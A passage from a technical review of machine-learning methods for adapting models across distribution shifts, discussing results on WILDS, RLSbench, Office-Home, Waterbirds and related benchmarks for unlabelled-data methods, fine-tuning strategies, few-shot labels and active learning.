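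The gaps on the text tasks are too small for the shares to mean much. The 11% on online comments is a gain of 0.3 points, while the standard deviation between runs of the same method was 2.6 points. Even correct labels helped little on these tasks, which both measure performance on groups that the model handles badly. Earlier work had found that models can do badly on such groups even with very large labelled training sets. Masked language modelling may have helped little because the network had already pre-trained on text that resembles comments and reviews.

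The review task also allows a rare comparison between labelled examples from the target domain and those from extra domains. Training on about 269,000 labelled reviews by the target reviewers raised the score by 2.2 points, while training on 2.9 million labelled reviews by other people raised it by only 0.5.

### Tumour slides

The clearest success was on the tumour slides, where SwAV pre-training raised accuracy at the target hospital from 82.0% to 91.4%, although Sagawa and colleagues had not tuned its pre-training settings. The standard deviation across runs also fell, from 7.4 points to 2.0.

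This task has no fully labelled reference, but we can still put a lower limit on the share of the gap that SwAV recovered. No reference can score above 100%, so the gap above the baseline is at most 18 points. SwAV closed 9.4 points, or at least 52% of the gap.

This result depends on giving the baseline the same augmentation as the other methods. Without augmentation, source-only training scored 70.8%. Measured against that score, the gain from the unlabelled slides would appear to be 20.6 points, but more than half of it would come from randomly altering the source slides.

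Augmentation based on how stains vary can improve accuracy nearly as much as pre-training on the unlabelled slides. In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) varied the colours of the source slides to imitate differences in the two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. This raised their source-only model's accuracy at the target hospital from 65.2% to 90.5%. SwAV pre-training on the unlabelled slides, with no augmentation during fine-tuning, reached 91.4%. Using both brought accuracy to 94.9%.

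Qu and Xie also designed an augmentation for the camera traps. It cuts out an animal and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has photographed the same species. With source labels and no unlabelled photographs, it reached a macro F1 of 36.1. ICON, a later input-only method from *Make the U in UDA Matter* (2023), scored 34.5 in the same comparison. The augmentation recovered about 33% of the gap between Sagawa and colleagues' baseline and reference, and ICON recovered about 19%. These shares are rough because they combine runs from different laboratories.

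### Explanations for the failures

Sagawa and colleagues point out that the successful methods rely heavily on augmentation, which researchers have developed mainly for photographs. On the wheat and molecule tasks, where they used no augmentation, every method they ran scored below the baseline. On molecules, average precision fell from 28.3 to 27.5 with Noisy Student and to 19.7 with Pseudo-Label.

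The wealth task shows that having an augmentation isn't enough for unlabelled data to help. Its satellite images have seven channels instead of the usual three colours, and augmenting them made no real difference to source-only training. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.49 for the baseline, 0.45 after SwAV pre-training and 0.30 with FixMatch.

They also suspect that FixMatch and Pseudo-Label update their pseudo-labels too early and too often. Noisy Student uses similar augmentation but generates pseudo-labels only after the teacher is fully trained, and it did much better on both the tumour slides and the satellite images.

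To check that their implementations worked, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on DomainNet, a standard benchmark for object recognition. The models had labels for photographs and had to classify sketches. The table gives each method's gain or loss in percentage points relative to source-only training with augmentation.

| Method | DomainNet | Tumour slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
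| CORAL | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.7 |
| DANN | +3.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 |
| Pseudo-Label | +0.2 | −14.3 | −1.1 |
| FixMatch | +14.3 | −11.0 | −2.7 |
| Noisy Student | +3.8 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| SwAV | +2.3 | +9.4 | +1.5 |

FixMatch was by far the best method on DomainNet but one of the worst on the real-world shifts. A researcher who tested it only on sketches would have recommended it for hospital data, where it lowered the score by 11 points. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Sagawa and colleagues used target labels to choose settings on DomainNet, as is common practice.

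The DomainNet result also casts doubt on the explanation about early pseudo-labels. FixMatch updates pseudo-labels just as early on DomainNet, so early updating can't always be harmful. Perhaps it is harmful only when the first predictions are poor. That would fit the difference between the tumour slides, where the networks started from random weights, and DomainNet, where they were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. But the satellite networks were pretrained on ImageNet too, and FixMatch still made them worse.

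A benchmark of this kind can show that a method failed on a data set, but not why. The tumour and camera-trap tasks differ in the number of classes, the starting weights, the measure of success, and whether the unlabelled images came from the target. Any of these differences could explain why SwAV helped with one and not the other. Testing an explanation requires changing one factor while keeping the rest fixed.

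### Changing only the class proportions

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) built *RLSbench* to test shifts in class proportions. They formed 56 pairs of source and target from 14 data sets, including the tumour slides and the satellite images. They then resampled each target to random class proportions at several levels of severity, and trained over 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs.

If a target has two equally common classes, their formula at the most severe level leaves one class with less than a tenth of the examples in about 62% of draws, compared with well under 1% at the mildest level.

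When the class proportions changed little or not at all, the adaptation methods often beat source-only training. At the severe levels, all of them except Noisy Student fell below it on the image data sets. Since the examples within each class came from the same pool throughout, the change in proportions must have caused the decline. The theory predicts this for alignment methods, but the same weakness also appeared in self-training and in methods that adapt at test time.

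Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections that work with almost any method. They first balance the classes in the source data. Before each pass through the data, they use the current pseudo-labels to draw a roughly balanced sample of target inputs. After training, they estimate the real target proportions with methods designed for label shift and adjust the predictions to match. Suppose the balanced model gives a patch a 40% probability of being a tumour, and the estimate is that 80% of target patches are tumours. The adjusted probability is

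$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx 73\%.$$

These data sets violate the label-shift assumption, but the estimate was still accurate enough to be useful. The two corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the proportions changed a lot, and they changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same.

With the corrections, FixMatch was the best method overall on images, although no method was best on every data set. On text, the best method was source-only training with adjusted predictions, which uses target inputs only to estimate the class proportions. Recomputing a network's normalisation statistics did badly without the corrections and very well with them, as expected for a method so sensitive to the mix of classes in a batch.

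The benchmark doesn't include self-supervised pre-training, so we can't use it to check whether SwAV's gain at the target hospital would persist if the proportion of tumours changed a lot.

### How contrastive pre-training crosses a shift

SwAV is a form of contrastive pre-training, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to copies of different images. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) investigated why this helps on a new distribution and found that it doesn't work by making source and target features look alike. On DomainNet, a classifier could identify an image's domain from the contrastive features with an error of 8%, compared with 14% for DANN's features.

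They explain the result with an example of four images: a sketch of a clock, a sketch of a butterfly, and a photograph of each. Only the sketches have labels, and the model has to classify the photographs. Augmentation sometimes makes two different images look alike. A tight crop might remove everything that distinguishes a clock from a butterfly, and removing the colour makes a photograph look more like a sketch.

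Let $\alpha$ measure how often augmentation connects images of the same class in different styles, $\beta$ images of different classes in the same style, and $\gamma$ images that differ in both. Let $\rho$ measure how often it connects copies of the same image. There are three ways to split the four images into pairs, and each split has a strength that determines whether the network learns it as a feature:

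| Split | Strength | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches from photographs | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ | 10 | 10 |
| Clocks from butterflies | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 8 | 4 |
| Clock sketch and butterfly photograph from the other two | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ | 4 | 8 |

Suppose the network can represent only two of these features. Both examples use $\rho=10$ and $\beta=4$. In example A, $\alpha=3$ and $\gamma=1$, so the network learns to separate the styles and the classes. A classifier trained on the sketches uses the class feature and gets both photographs right. In example B, $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=3$, so the network learns the mixed split instead of the class split. A classifier that is perfect on the sketches then gets both photographs wrong.

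Example B is the reversed world again. Source labels and target inputs can't rule it out by themselves, so contrastive pre-training relies on the augmentations to do so. This works if changing an image's class and style together is harder than changing either one alone, that is, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both greater than $\gamma$.

Shen and colleagues estimated these quantities for 12 pairs of domains in DomainNet by measuring how often a classifier confused the relevant groups of augmented images. After they adjusted for how hard each target was, the ratios $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$ explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy. With two fitted parameters and only 12 points, this is suggestive at best. Another experiment is more convincing because they changed the pre-training data. They pre-trained only on images whose domain was easy to recognise, which left out the images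 that best connect source and target. Accuracy was 4% to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size.

Contrastive pre-training was competitive in their tests, but much of its advantage came from strong augmentation. It averaged 44.9% across the 12 DomainNet pairs, compared with 26.7% for source-only training with ordinary augmentation. With the same strong augmentation, source-only training rose to 37.7% and DANN rose from 38.4% to 45.8%, slightly above contrastive pre-training.

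Qu and Xie later applied the connectivity test to two of the WILDS data sets. The tumour slides met the condition, with estimates of 0.160 for $\alpha$, 0.198 for $\beta$ and 0.152 for $\gamma$. The camera traps narrowly failed it, with 0.116, 0.071 and 0.076. Consistent with this, contrastive pre-training helped greatly on the slides and hardly at all on the camera traps. In the four-image example, this kind of failure makes the classifier less certain about the photographs without reversing its answers.

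The camera-trap evidence is weak, though. The estimates of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are very close, and each is an average over only 15 pairs of groups. Qu and Xie's camera-trap network was also pre-trained on ImageNet, so their result isn't evidence about pre-training on wildlife photographs. Sagawa and colleagues did pre-train on images from the extra cameras, but that also failed.

### Larger pre-trained models

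The networks in WILDS 2.0 are small by current standards. Larger pre-trained models have scored much higher on the camera traps without using the unlabelled images. Qu and Xie fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on the source labels and reached a macro F1 of 42.8, or 44.2 with the pasted animals. The fully labelled reference of 2021, which used the correct labels for over 700,000 extra images, scored 44.0.

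This doesn't mean the gap has closed, because the recovered share compares versions of the same network, and a CLIP model also trained on the hidden labels would probably score well above 44. The difference between source and target scores is less informative, but it shrank from 16.0 points for Qu and Xie's small source-only model to 12.5 for CLIP.

More recent studies of CLIP on these data sets have focused on better ways to fine-tune it with source labels. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a smaller CLIP model does badly on both the camera traps and the satellite images when given only the class names. Fine-tuning on source labels helps a lot on both tasks. The paper's proposed method had the best target score on each, although a simpler penalty matched it on the satellite images.

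*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) also reports that a new fine-tuning method consistently improved robustness in tests with four versions of CLIP. It measures ordinary accuracy instead of macro F1 or accuracy in the worst region, so its scores aren't comparable with the 2021 references. These studies therefore don't establish how much of the gap remains for the satellite images, where it was widest. Measuring that would require training a current model on source labels alone, then with the unlabelled target images, and then with their correct labels.

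Work on street scenes, which usually adapts models from computer-generated images to real photographs, comes closer to this comparison. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025) reports that recent pre-trained vision models adapted with unlabelled target images perform nearly as well as fully supervised ones. According to the paper, it is unclear how much of this success is due to the target images, because fine-tuning the same models on the source labels alone is a much stronger baseline than it used to be.

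Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024) reported similar evidence earlier in *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, where they added a pre-trained vision model to an input-only method. They scored the method by the overlap between predicted and true regions. With networks of equal size, it beat the previous best by 1.2 points on the target whose images it had used, and by 6.1 points on data from outside both the source and the target. A model 3.6 times larger raised these gains to 3.1 and 10.3 points. The pre-trained model helped most where the method had no target inputs to learn from, which suggests that broad pre-training and target inputs provide some of the same information.

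Input-only methods for street scenes can still be improved somewhat. Cheon and colleagues used the pre-trained model DINOv3 to compute a fixed reference point for each class from labelled source images, and trained the target features to move towards these points. Combined with object outlines from SAM, another pre-trained model, this added 1.3 and 1.4 points on two standard tasks over a baseline that already used the target images. The gains therefore measure the value of the two pre-trained models, not how much the unlabelled images contribute.

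## Experiments with a few labelled target examples

A few target labels can provide information that unlabelled inputs lack, but in GeSS, Zou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 labels made the model worse on eight of the ten shifts. They fine-tuned every parameter of the network. Developers can instead change only some of the parameters, and much of the research on small samples is about which ones to change.

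### What to update

Full fine-tuning continues training all of a trained model's weights on the new labels. A linear probe freezes the featuriser and trains only a linear head. Developers can also train a few layers and freeze the rest, or freeze the whole network and train a small module added to it.

A common module is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

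$$W'=W+BA.$$

If $W$ is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 768 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 768, so training adjusts 24,576 numbers, about 4% as many.

By the break-even rule, estimating fewer quantities takes fewer labels. But this only helps if the frozen part of the network already suits the target, because a linear probe can't recover information that the featuriser has discarded.

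### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Full fine-tuning can also fail for a reason unrelated to noisy estimates. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains this failure with a two-layer linear model, and a case with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism.

Suppose the correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$, and a pre-trained featuriser already computes the right feature, $x_1+x_2$. A new head multiplies this feature by $v$, which should be 2 but starts at 0. Every training example has $x_2=0$, while target inputs vary in both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

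A linear probe changes only $v$. Training raises $v$ to 2, and the model is then correct on every input, including inputs unlike any in the training set.

Full fine-tuning also changes the featuriser's weight on $x_1$, which starts at 1. Raising either this weight or $v$ increases the prediction, so gradient descent raises both until their product is 2. With small steps, training ends with $v\approx1.25$ and a weight of about 1.60. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 1 because $x_2$ is always zero in training, so this weight doesn't affect the training loss. The model makes no errors on the training distribution, but for the target input $(0,1)$ it predicts 1.25 instead of 2.

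Stopping early wouldn't help, because $v$ never rises above 1.25 during training. Training a linear probe first helps because the head then starts at 2, which leaves no training error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In a real network, some error remains after the probe, so fine-tuning still changes the features, but Kumar and colleagues found that they changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning.

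They tested this in 2022 on ten shifts, including DomainNet and satellite images from new regions. They started from networks pre-trained with CLIP or a contrastive method called MoCo-v2, trained them on source labels, and averaged the accuracies:

| Training on source labels | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Linear probe | 83% | 66% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | about 86% | about 69% |

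Full fine-tuning did better on the target than the linear probe when the pre-trained features were worse (from an earlier version of MoCo) or when the shift was very small.

None of these models trained on target labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about small target samples, but the same thing could plausibly happen with them. A hundred labelled target images show only some of the ways target images vary, so fine-tuning might adjust the features for those images while leaving them inconsistent for the rest. The losses in GeSS are consistent with this, but also with ordinary overfitting.

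### Changing only some layers

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained each network on source data, then fine-tuned only one block of its layers on a small labelled target sample. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects, fine-tuning only the first block beat fine-tuning the whole network by almost three points on average. Early layers were a good choice even with one labelled image per class.

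The best block to fine-tune depended on the shift. The first block was best for corrupted images, and a middle block was best when the target contained new subtypes of familiar classes, such as different vegetables. The last layer was best when the relation between features and labels had changed, including when the source labels were correlated with a spurious cue.

They also fine-tuned a CLIP model on two of the WILDS tasks. The table gives target accuracy, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets:

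| Layers fine-tuned on target labels | Satellite images | Tumour slides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 86.2 |
| All | 38.9 (0.5) | 92.3 (1.7) |
| Embedding layer, which reads the pixels | 36.0 (0.1) | 95.6 (0.4) |
| First three | 39.8 (1.0) | 92.5 (0.5) |
| Last three | 44.9 (2.6) | 87.5 (4.1) |
| Last layer | 36.9 (5.5) | 90.1 (1.5) |

The slides differ in low-level appearance, so it makes sense that the layer nearest the pixels needs to change. In the satellite images, the shape and spacing of buildings matter more, and later layers represent those.

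But a developer has to choose which layers to tune before knowing the results. Tuning the embedding layer was the best choice for the slides but gained only half a point on the satellite images. Lee and colleagues tested two automatic rules based on gradients, which could beat full fine-tuning but not the best manual choice. A developer could compare the options on held-out labels, but with 100 labels, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, nearly as large as the difference on the slides between tuning the embedding layer and tuning everything. Lee and colleagues also chose their learning rates and stopping points by accuracy on held-out target labels, which a developer would have to take from the few available.

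Updating only early layers also helped without labels. Lee and colleagues adapted models at test time with MEMO, which reduces the entropy of a model's average prediction over several altered copies of an image. On CIFAR-10-C, updating all the weights raised accuracy from 67.8% to 69.7%, while updating only the first layer raised it to 75.4%. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, updating all the weights as images arrived reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. Restricting which layers are updated can therefore protect a model from a misleading unlabelled loss as well as from overfitting a few labels.

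### Ten labels per class or every unlabelled image

*Domain Borders Are There to Be Crossed With Federated Few-Shot Adaptation* (Röder, Raab and Schleif, 2025) compares a few labels with a large set of unlabelled inputs. Its system, FedAcross+, is for waste-sorting plants whose cameras differ and whose devices can't do much computation. A server trains a network on source data. Each plant freezes the featuriser and the classifier, and trains one small layer between them on its own labelled images. The plant then averages the features of its labelled images in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average.

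Among the methods they compared it with is SHOT, which starts from a trained source model and adapts it to unlabelled target images by making its predictions confident and varied. These are the average accuracies on Office-Home, the benchmark of everyday objects in four styles:

| Method | Target data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | None | 46.1% |
| SHOT | All images, unlabelled | 71.8% |
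| LCCS | 5 labels per class | 67.8% |
| FedAcross+ | 5 labels per class | 59.9% |
| FedAcross+ | 10 labels per class | 70.9% |

SHOT scored less than one point higher than FedAcross+ and needed no target labels, while FedAcross+ needed 650, about one for every six images in a target style. Röder and colleagues stress that SHOT needs about six times as many images, but images are usually easier to collect than labels.

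The method mattered about as much as the number of labels. LCCS, which adapts the statistics in a network's normalisation layers, beat FedAcross+ by eight points when both used five labels per class. But LCCS needs a computationally heavy search for its starting values, which is a disadvantage on a small device.

Röder and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, which is risky because the score for the source-only baseline varies between papers. A later comparison that also used a ResNet-50 reports 58.7% for source-only training and the same 71.8% for SHOT. Against that baseline, SHOT gained 13 points instead of 26, and the gain from ten labels per class is also 13 points smaller.

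The simulated waste-sorting tasks used even fewer labels. Each plant had ten classes with three labels each, or 30 labels per plant.

| Shift | No labels | 3 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, everyday photographs to product images | 87.8% | 84.4% | 89.4% | 93.5% |
| Office-Home, product images to everyday photographs | 78.7% | 75.7% | 84.4% | 88.9% |
| DomainNet, clip art to photographs | 54.5% | 54.7% | 57.8% | 66.5% |
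| DomainNet, photographs to clip art | 65.0% | 69.0% | 76.9% | 83.2% |

On the two Office-Home tasks, using three labels per class gave worse results than using none. The source model already did well on them, and an average over three images is a noisy estimate of what a class looks like. The same number of labels helped on the harder shift from photographs to clip art, and the break-even rule predicts both results.

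### Combining labels with unlabelled inputs

FedAcross+ doesn't use the unlabelled target images, SHOT doesn't use target labels, and Daumé compares training on source labels, on target labels and on both. None of these experiments shows the effect of combining labelled and unlabelled target data. Training on both, together with labelled source data, is called semi-supervised domain adaptation.

Ha and Chen cite Saito and colleagues (2019) as showing that this helps on images. Saito and colleagues tested their method, minimax entropy, on DomainNet with one and three labels per target class. The method represents each class by a vector and assigns an image to the class whose vector is closest to the image's features. At first, the class vectors mostly reflect the source, because there are far more source labels. Training therefore moves the vectors to make predictions on unlabelled target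 images less certain, which draws the vectors towards the target. At the same time, it adjusts the featuriser to make those predictions more certain, which gathers the target images around the vectors. The few target labels help keep each group of images matched to the right class.

In Ha and Chen's own simulations, combining alignment with fine-tuning did better than either alone. But the models were linear, and the unlabelled inputs showed exactly the kind of shift that the method assumed.

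Large pre-trained models change the comparison between unlabelled inputs and a few labels, because they already contain much of what a developer might otherwise learn from unlabelled target images. *DAM* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combined CLIP, unlabelled images and labels for 5% of the target images. On Office-Home, that is about 190 labels per target style, or three per class.

Their method first uses the labels to tune CLIP's text prompts. CLIP and the target model then take turns training each other. CLIP learns from the labelled images and from the 16 images per class on which the target model is most confident, while the target model learns from the whole target set. In the target model's training, each labelled image has ten times the weight of an unlabelled one, but the unlabelled images still make up about two-thirds of the total weight because there are so many more of them.

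| Target data on Office-Home | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 72.2% |
| Unlabelled images | 71.8% (SHOT) | 76.3% (DIFO) |
| Unlabelled images and 5% labels | 79.3% (MHPL) | 82.0% (MHPL with DAM) |

Chen and colleagues report that simply adding labels to DIFO, an existing method that uses CLIP, raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. They contrast this with a 7.5-point gain without CLIP, which matches the difference between SHOT and MHPL in the table.

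Neither figure measures the value of the labels alone. SHOT and MHPL are different methods, and the best input-only method without CLIP in the same comparison scored 75.4%, only 3.9 points below MHPL. The 1.1 points could come from the labelled images themselves. Chen and colleagues define the goal as low error on the whole target set, which includes those images. If they also measured accuracy that way, a model that started at 76.3% and only memorised correct labels for a random 5% of the images would gain 1.2 points.

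DAM's larger gain suggests that labels are still useful alongside CLIP, but part of the gain comes from the new training procedure. The choice of pre-trained model can matter more than the labels or the procedure. COSMO, with a stronger version of CLIP, reached 86.4% on Office-Home without target labels.

The table also has no row for a CLIP model fine-tuned on the 5% labels alone, so we can't tell how much the unlabelled images still contribute.

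In *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, Liu, Deng and Shao (2026) trained on labelled images alone. They added LoRA modules to CLIP's image encoder and gave it one or five images for each of five classes. They compared two kinds of text prompt, the plain class name and a detailed description of what the class looks like.

On satellite scenes and diseased crops, the detailed descriptions improved accuracy by 8 to 22 points before fine-tuning but by only 0.7 to 3 points afterwards, because the model had already learned from the labelled images most of what the descriptions would have added. On skin lesions and chest X-rays, the descriptions gave no advantage before fine-tuning and a small one afterwards, although the chest X-ray result was weak with one label per class.

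Unlabelled images might become redundant after fine-tuning, as the descriptions did for satellite scenes, or they might become more useful. Liu and colleagues didn't train on any, so their results don't show which. The results do suggest that how much an extra source of information helps before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it helps afterwards. An experiment to test this would have to fine-tune the same CLIP model on the same labels, with and without the unlabelled images.

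### Choosing which inputs to label

A developer can also use unlabelled inputs, without training on them, to choose which examples are worth labelling. This is called active learning.

In *AHA*, Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024) studied a model that receives a mixture of inputs after deployment. In their main experiments, 40% of the inputs were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs like those in the source data, 50% were photographs of the same kinds of objects with added noise, and 10% were images that belonged to none of the known classes. In one version, this last group showed textures, and the model had to classify the noisy objects and reject the textures.

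An existing model scores every input by how unfamiliar it seems. AHA looks for the score at which textures and known objects are equally common, because labelling the highest-scoring images would waste many labels on obvious textures, and labelling low-scoring ones would waste them on ordinary photographs. It uses half the labels to find that point, requesting them within a range of scores that narrows as they come in. It uses the other half on images just above and below the point, then trains the classifier and the detector on the source data and all the new labels.

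The table below shows the results with 1,000 labels. The last column gives the share of textures that the detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs.

| Target data | Accuracy on noisy objects | Textures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| Unlabelled inputs (SCONE) | 85.6% | 37.2% |
| 1,000 labels, chosen at random | 89.2% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 labels, chosen by AHA | 90.5% | 5.6% |

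Labelling randomly chosen examples gave more than 90% of AHA's gain in accuracy over the source-only model, so most of the improvement came from having labels at all. The choice of examples mattered more for detection, probably because textures were rare. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 of them.

The paper claims gains from "only a few hundred human annotations", but its main results use 1,000. The tests with smaller budgets used a different mixture, with 30% textures. There AHA reached 85.1% accuracy on noisy objects with 100 labels and 88.8% with 500. Labelling the most unfamiliar images instead gave 79.8% and 85.4%, and 88.3% with 1,000 labels. So AHA needed at most half as many labels as that rule to reach similar accuracy. Random choice would have been a harder test, since 500 random images from this mixture would include about 200 noisy objects, nearly as many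 as the 219 that AHA selected.

*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, compared seven ways of scoring images on the mixture with 10% textures. Again with 1,000 labels, accuracy on noisy objects ranged from 88.7% to 90.3%. Random choice reached 89.2%, ahead of two of the six more elaborate methods, including BADGE, which is designed to pick images that are both uncertain and varied.

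The best rule for choosing which images to label also changed with the mixture. In the companion study, with 100 labels and few textures, labelling the most unfamiliar images worked better than labelling those near the boundary of the familiar ones (86.6% against 85.1%). In the AHA experiment, with 500 labels and more textures, labelling the images near the boundary worked better (87.6% against 85.4%). The two experiments also used different scores, so the mixture may not be the only reason. But 413 of the 500 most unfamiliar images in the second experiment were textures, which did not help the classifier recognise noisy objects.

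The learner matters too. Chen and colleagues tried their training method with three ways of choosing the 5% of images to label. On Office-Home, a rule called CoreSet, which spreads its choices widely over the data, was the worst of the three without DAM and the best with it:

| Selection rule | Without DAM | With DAM |
|---|---|---|
| CoreSet | 75.2% | 83.9% |
| ELPT | 77.0% | 81.9% |
| MHPL | 79.3% | 82.0% |

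ELPT and MHPL use their own training methods, so the first column reflects differences in training as well as in the choice of images. Even so, the best rule for choosing images with an older network may not be the best for one that learns from CLIP.

All of these rules can search a stored collection, but items on a conveyor belt go past only once. Röder and colleagues describe a rule for this case, which requests a label with a probability proportional to

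$$\phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the item's feature vector and $\Sigma$ measures how the features of the labelled items vary. Suppose the labelled items have a variance of 4 in a colour feature and 0.25 in a shape feature, with no correlation between the two. An item that scores 1 on shape and 0 on colour is then sixteen times as likely to get a label as one with the reverse scores. Röder and colleagues left this rule out of their own accuracy experiments, which used randomly chosen labelled images.

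### What a small sample costs

Studies usually measure labelling effort by the number of labels. But if an everyday object takes five seconds to label, the 650 labels that FedAcross+ used on Office-Home take less than an hour. If a pathologist needs ten minutes for each slide, 650 labels take 108 hours. A laboratory labelling everyday objects should probably just label more images, while one labelling slides has good reason to try unlabelled data first.

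The number of labels per class understates the work involved, because somebody has to find examples of each class. If 5% of slides contain a tumour, a pathologist has to examine about 100 slides to find five that do. Active learning could shorten this search, but AHA chooses each image in its first phase using the answers so far, so several annotators can't divide the work in advance. Its experiments also assume that every answer is correct, though images near a boundary may be the hardest for people to label.

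Accuracy varies with which examples are drawn for labelling, and a developer gets only one draw. Liu and colleagues averaged over 800 random draws with one label per class and 400 with five, using the same draws for both kinds of prompt, so their comparison is much more precise than one based on three runs. But the average doesn't show how badly a single draw can turn out. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points between draws, the average of 800 would have a standard error of only 0.3 points, yet about one developer in six would end up more than 8 points below that average.

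The count of labels a method uses should include those used for tuning. Liu and colleagues needed none for this because they fixed the settings in advance and used the same ones for both prompts and both sample sizes. This is realistic for a developer with five labels per class, although fine-tuning might have performed better with tuned settings.

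## Experiments where the training data fit several rules

A single target label can be enough when only two rules are possible, and researchers have built datasets that create this situation on purpose.

The best-known example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds from a separate collection. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. In the other 240, it does not. In the test images, the background is unrelated to the bird. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

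Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, removed the 240 exceptions to create Waterbirds-CC, where CC stands for complete correlation. A model that recognises birds and a model that recognises water now make the same predictions on every source image, so they have the same error on both training and held-out source images. Collecting more source images would not distinguish them.

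Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also reversed the task, so that the model had to classify the background and ignore the bird. Without the exceptions, the two tasks have identical training images and labels, so the source data don't show which task the developer intends. Networks trained on such images had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on birds and 36.1% on backgrounds.

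When several rules fit the training data, the rule a network learns depends on the training procedure, which tends to favour the feature that is easier to learn, though the results can be erratic. Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on images without the exceptions, and its worst-group accuracy on birds was 7.0%.

Even a few exceptions to the wrong rule in the source data can favour the right one. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, perturbed the training images after training and looked for those whose predicted class changed. These tend to be the exceptions, because the network has fitted them one by one instead of with a shared rule. Using them to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The method needed no target data, so gains on standard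 Waterbirds are weaker evidence that target data help than gains on Waterbirds-CC are.

### DivDis: heads that make independent predictions

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, DivDis, trains one featuriser with several heads. Every head learns the source labels, but on unlabelled target inputs the heads train to make statistically independent predictions. A few target labels then determine which head to keep. If $\hat y_i$ is head $i$'s prediction on a target input, the training loss is

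$$\sum_i L_{\text{source}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The middle term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. The last term keeps each head's predicted class proportions close to $p(y)$, the proportions the developer expects, which stops a head from giving every target input the same label.

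Suppose the source images show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled target images show all four combinations equally often. A head that fits the source labels has to get cows on grass and camels on sand right, but it can label cows on sand and camels on grass however it likes. That leaves four possible rules. A head can go by the animal, go by the background, predict "cow" if either cue suggests a cow, or predict "cow" only if both do. The penalties for some pairs of heads are as follows:

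| Rules of the two heads | Mutual information | Class-proportion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and animal | 0.69 | 0 |
| Animal and either cue | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Either cue and both cues | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Animal and background | 0 | 0 |

Training therefore favours one head that uses the animal and one that uses the background, but the loss is the same whichever is right. A label for a cow on sand shows which head is right, while a label for a cow on grass doesn't help because both heads already classify it correctly. DivDis normally requests labels for the images on which the heads disagree most. Labelling randomly chosen images would also work here, since the heads disagree on half the images and four random choices would include none of that half only 6% of the time.

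With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC. When Lee and colleagues instead trained two networks independently and chose between them with the same procedure, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. The labels were of little use without two different rules to choose between, which DivDis learned using the unlabelled images.

DivDis with 4 labels also beat last-layer retraining with 128 in tests on completely correlated data. The retrained models had no access to the unlabelled images, so this doesn't show that DivDis makes better use of labels alone. DivDis also uses its labels only to choose between two heads, which takes far less information than estimating the weights of a new head.

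A developer can sometimes choose a head without any target labels. In the MNIST-CIFAR task, each image joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a car or truck. The label is meant to describe the vehicle, but in the source data zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks. Source-only training did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while DivDis scored over 75%. A map of the pixels that influenced each head showed that one used the digit and the other the vehicle. Anyone who knows what the label means could use that map to choose the right head, but they would have to know this from outside the data.

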